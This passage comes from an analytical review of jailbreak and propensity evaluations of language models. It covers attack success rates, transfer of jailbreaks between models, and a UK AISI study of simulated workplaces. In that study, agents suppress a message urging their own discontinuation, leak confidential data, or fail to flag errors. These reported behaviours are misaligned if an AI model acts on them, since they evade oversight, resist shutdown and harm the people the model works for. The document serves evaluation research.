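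The comparison with Fable 5.1 has another weakness. The institute attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer attacker model, which may explain some of the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would settle this, but the institute has not done so.

Fable 5 also returned an empty response to 44% of the persuasion and tree-search attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the tree-search prompts each model answered, the success rates were nearly equal, so the institute attributes most of Fable 5's advantage under that attack to declining more often. That explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the models are equally vulnerable, because they answered different sets of prompts and declining also prevents harmful output.

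### Rankings of more than three models

Three models are too few for a good test of rankings, because two unrelated orderings of three models agree completely one time in six. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) compares ten models under 30 attacks, using the same judge and software. The average ASR against GPT-3.5 was 78.8%, and no attack scored below 50%. Success against newer models was much more uneven, and some models with low averages had severe weaknesses to particular attacks. Testing only a few attacks would have been enough to show that GPT-3.5 was broadly vulnerable, but could have missed the severe weaknesses in some of the other models.

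GPT-4o averaged 74.5% under the 30 attacks. In the paraphrase tests by Addepalli and colleagues, GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers 12 times as often as GPT-4o. The order is the same in both studies, but the gap nearly disappears under strong attacks, so even a correct ranking can be a poor guide to how much safer one model is than another.

Models can also keep the same order when the judge changes. In the comparison of eight attacks by Nguyen and colleagues, the average rate over all three models was 68.3% with the keyword rule, 20.0% with the trained classifier and 26.8% with the rubric judge. The models ranked the same under each judge, although the ranking of the attacks changed. This is weak evidence for a propensity, because there were only three models and the judges mostly labelled the same answers.

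### Predicting a model's rate from its other answers

A stronger test forecasts the rate of a model that nobody has fully evaluated. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, did this for 79 models and 2,622 prompts. The prompts covered 11 harmful categories and also included harmless requests. The method has three steps:

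1. Send the same prompts to every model and turn each answer into an embedding.
2. Place the models on a map with eight dimensions, so that models whose answers have similar embeddings are close together.
3. Predict a new model's ASR from the known ASRs of nearby models.

In one experiment, Helm and colleagues built the map from answers to a single category of prompts. They then predicted a model's ASR on another category by averaging the ASRs of the five nearest models on the map. Every category, including the harmless prompts, gave better predictions than the average over all models. The harmless prompts did about as well as the median harmful category. They conclude that the map captures a general pattern of behaviour rather than separate weaknesses to each type of request.

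That conclusion is a little too strong. They also found that the models were arranged in similar ways in categories with similar wording, with a correlation of 0.65. This pattern could not appear if the arrangement were the same in every category, so some of the behaviour must depend on the topic.

In another experiment, they repeatedly divided the models at random into 50 with known ASRs and 29 to predict. They then tried to identify the most vulnerable quarter. Guessing would score about 0.25 on this task, and perfect identification would score 1. Combining the map with a direct count of successes scored 0.84 with ten prompts and 0.94 with 50. The map helped most when there were few prompts. With 50 prompts, the direct count, which is essentially a fresh-sample test, received 73% of the weight.

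These are good results for prediction on held-out inputs, but they concern the ASR across a whole benchmark. A model's average over thousands of requests could be predictable even if the share of harmful outputs among typos and paraphrases of one request were not. The models also range from Llama 3.2 1B to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and models that differ this much are easier to rank than three recent models from one company. Most of the results use a keyword judge, so the predicted rates partly reflect how often a model refuses. Across models, however, the keyword judge's rates correlated at 0.86 with those from a GPT-4o-mini judge.

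The method also worked on 100 versions of one small model, Gemma 3 4B, that differed only in their system prompts. Their attack success rates (ASRs) ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%. This variation isn't evidence against a propensity for harmful output, because system prompts are relevant to how a model behaves, and some of these contained explicit safety rules.

### Whether the same inputs work on different models

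Two models can have the same failure rate even when they fail on different inputs. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared failures input by input in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They combined 313 harmful requests with 33 jailbreak strategies to get 10,329 inputs, and collected ten answers to each from 20 open models. The StrongREJECT judge scored the answers from 0 to 1.

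They defined an input's strength on one model as its average score over ten answers, and counted it as a success on another if its best score was at least 0.5. They then measured how well strength on the first model separated successes from failures on the second. To measure how alike two models are, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in each model's internal activations. Similarity is the fraction of neighbour pairs that the two models share.

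Strong inputs always transferred well between very similar models, and they also transferred well between some dissimilar ones. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

Angell, Brinkmann and He then changed the similarity directly by training one model on another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixed with 5,120 of its own refusals to keep it safe. In one of the three pairs they tried, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, inputs strong on the retrained model worked better on the model it had learned to imitate. This suggests that the two models had come to share weaknesses, even though the retraining used no harmful answers.

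Another explanation is that the refusals made the retrained model more resistant, so only jailbreaks that work on almost any model still counted as strong. In that case, transfer to an unrelated third model would have risen just as much, so measuring that transfer would distinguish the two explanations.

The transfer results are evidence that failures depend on features the models share, not just on one evaluator's luck in sampling. They don't show that the share of inputs eliciting harmful output from a model in one neighbourhood predicts the share in another, because the study compared models on the same inputs.

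### Predicting results on unfamiliar tasks

To test whether their proposed latent traits improve predictions, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which questions a model would answer correctly, using ratings of each question on 18 capabilities. They then added a rating for how much the question encourages a model to answer beyond its knowledge. On 360 questions, half of them unanswerable, this raised the average AUROC (where guessing scores 0.5) from about 0.68 to 0.69.

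They also tried six existing benchmarks not designed to measure propensities. When the classifier predicted results on a benchmark left out of its training, adding propensity ratings raised the AUROC by 0.019 on average and improved it for 10 of 12 models. When the training data included questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was only 0.0015 and could easily be due to chance. This pattern is encouraging because a useful trait should help most on unfamiliar tasks, but the improvement is small.

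Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe this as propensities from one benchmark predicting behaviour on other tasks, but the classifier was given ratings of the questions, not the models' estimated positions θ. The experiment therefore shows that the scales capture something about which questions a model gets wrong, but it doesn't show that a model's θ stays the same across benchmarks.

Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) released a larger set of scales in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, with rubrics and 8,376 test items for 28 propensities, such as conformity and need for power. None of the 28 is a tendency to answer harmful requests. A rating model recovered an item's exact intended range only 30.5% of the time, but came within one level at both ends 83.2% of the time. The release doesn't estimate any model's propensities.

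### Changing one detail at a time

In *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the UK's AISI avoided comparing absolute rates. They varied 12 factors in 11 simulated workplaces and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models. In one workplace, an AI assistant sorts messages for a chief executive and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. The researchers call such actions unsanctioned behaviour. Six of the factors are strategic, such as a conflict between the AI's goals and those of its operators. The other six include the date and explicit instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour.

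They chose each factor's setting at random and fitted a logistic regression:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂))).

P is the probability of unsanctioned behaviour, b sets the base rate, and cᵢ(Fᵢ) is the effect of the chosen setting of factor i. The effects add to the log-odds, where the odds are P/(1 − P). With b = −3 and no other effects, P is 4.7%. If goal conflict adds 0.4, the odds rise by a factor of about 1.5 and P becomes 6.9%. The same effect would raise a 50% base rate to 60%.

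The regression is Bayesian, so it starts with assumptions about plausible values and updates them with the data. Each effect starts from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, under which an effect is unlikely to change the odds by more than a factor of about seven. When the researchers combine models and workplaces, each pairing keeps its own b, but all pairings share the same effects. If unsanctioned behaviour almost never occurs, the result stays close to the starting assumptions, so the researchers left six of the 23 models out of one of their main comparisons.

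The researchers' first versions of the workplaces produced almost no unsanctioned behaviour, so the researchers modified them until some appeared. This creates a risk of circular analysis, which means selecting a situation because its result was high and then treating that result as a finding. Suppose a team tries 50 scenarios that threaten an AI with replacement, with 20 runs each, and the true rate is 2% in every scenario, with or without the threat. There is a 95% chance that at least one scenario will show a rate of 10% or more. If the team picks that scenario, removes the threat and runs it again, the rate will probably fall towards 2%. The threat will then seem to have caused the behaviour even though it had no effect.

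Järviniemi and colleagues tested each modification on randomly chosen models and random combinations of factors, which made them less likely to tune a workplace to one model or setting. The protection was incomplete because they sampled some settings more often than others. Goal conflict, for example, was present in 75% of runs. They acknowledge that there is "no canonical choice of a sampling distribution", which is the second premise of the artefact argument.

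In UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, the most consistent effects came from giving the AI a goal and from goal conflict. These factors increased unsanctioned behaviour in 92% of the cases with a clear effect, as the researchers had predicted. Strategic factors accounted for about half of the explained variation, but the paper points out that this fraction depends on which factors the researchers included.

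Among the irrelevant factors, the date and the name of the tag around the AI's reasoning had very small effects, as we would expect if the behaviour came from a propensity. But adding material unrelated to the task increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, decreased it in Meta's and hardly affected Google's. A ranking of these companies' models could therefore depend on how much unrelated material the evaluator includes.

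The published counts also show large reversals between models from one scenario to another. Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked confidential information in response to a fake government request in 77% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In a workplace where the AI should flag a wrong automated decision, Gemini failed to do so in 17% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 94%. Some of the failures in this second scenario may be confusion about the task. Still, the study is better evidence that models tend to respond to goal conflict than that they have a general rate of bad behaviour. It also measures agents' actions in workplaces that researchers had adjusted to elicit them, not harmful answers to altered requests.

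### The missing experiment

A direct test would measure the same models in several neighbourhoods of the same requests. One design would use 12 models, some of them closely related, and 200 harmful requests. The five neighbourhoods could be scattered character edits, paraphrases from each of two generators, translations, and questions written from harmful answers. The experiment would collect 600,000 answers if each neighbourhood had 50 versions of each request and each model answered each version once. That is slightly fewer than the number of runs in the AISI study and less than a third of the two million answers in the transfer study.

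Adding requests would reduce the standard error of the average share more than adding versions of each request would. If shares varied between requests as much as GPT-4o's did for paraphrases, the standard error of a 2.2% average share would be about 0.44 percentage points. Using 1,000 versions per request would only reduce it to 0.42 points, while doubling the number of requests would reduce it to 0.31.

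One judge would label all the answers, but its errors could differ between models and neighbourhoods, so people would check 100 flagged answers for each of the 60 combinations, or 6,000 in total. They would also label some answers the judge did not flag, in case it misses more harm from some models than others.

The analysis could separate the sources of variation with a model similar to AISI's:

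log-odds of the share = μ + a(model) + b(neighbourhood) + c(model, neighbourhood).

Here μ is the overall level. The b term raises or lowers the share for all models together without changing their order. The a term is the best candidate for a propensity, and the c term changes the order of the models. In the earlier example, model A is 1.7 below model B on the log-odds scale for typos and 1.8 above it for rewordings, so almost all of the difference between them comes from the c term.

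An evaluator could compare two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so if the rankings agree on 60 and disagree on 6, τ is 0.82. Unrelated rankings of twelve models would usually give a τ between −0.4 and 0.4. To get a confidence interval, the evaluator would repeatedly draw 200 requests with replacement, keep all the answers to each request together, and recalculate τ.

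Sampling error alone can reverse the order of two similar models, so τ between neighbourhoods needs to be compared with τ between two fresh samples from one neighbourhood. If τ is 0.85 between the fresh samples and 0.80 between neighbourhoods, the choice of neighbourhood hardly affects the ranking. If τ between neighbourhoods is instead 0.20, each ranking mainly describes its own neighbourhood. The evaluator could also predict the shares in one neighbourhood from those in the other four, and check whether the models' shares predict how often an adaptive attack with a fixed budget succeeds against each model.

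Researchers could try a smaller version of this test on the answers from the transfer study, which has 33 versions of each request, one for each jailbreak strategy. They could divide the strategies into two groups, calculate each model's share of harmful answers in each group, and compare the two rankings of the 20 models.
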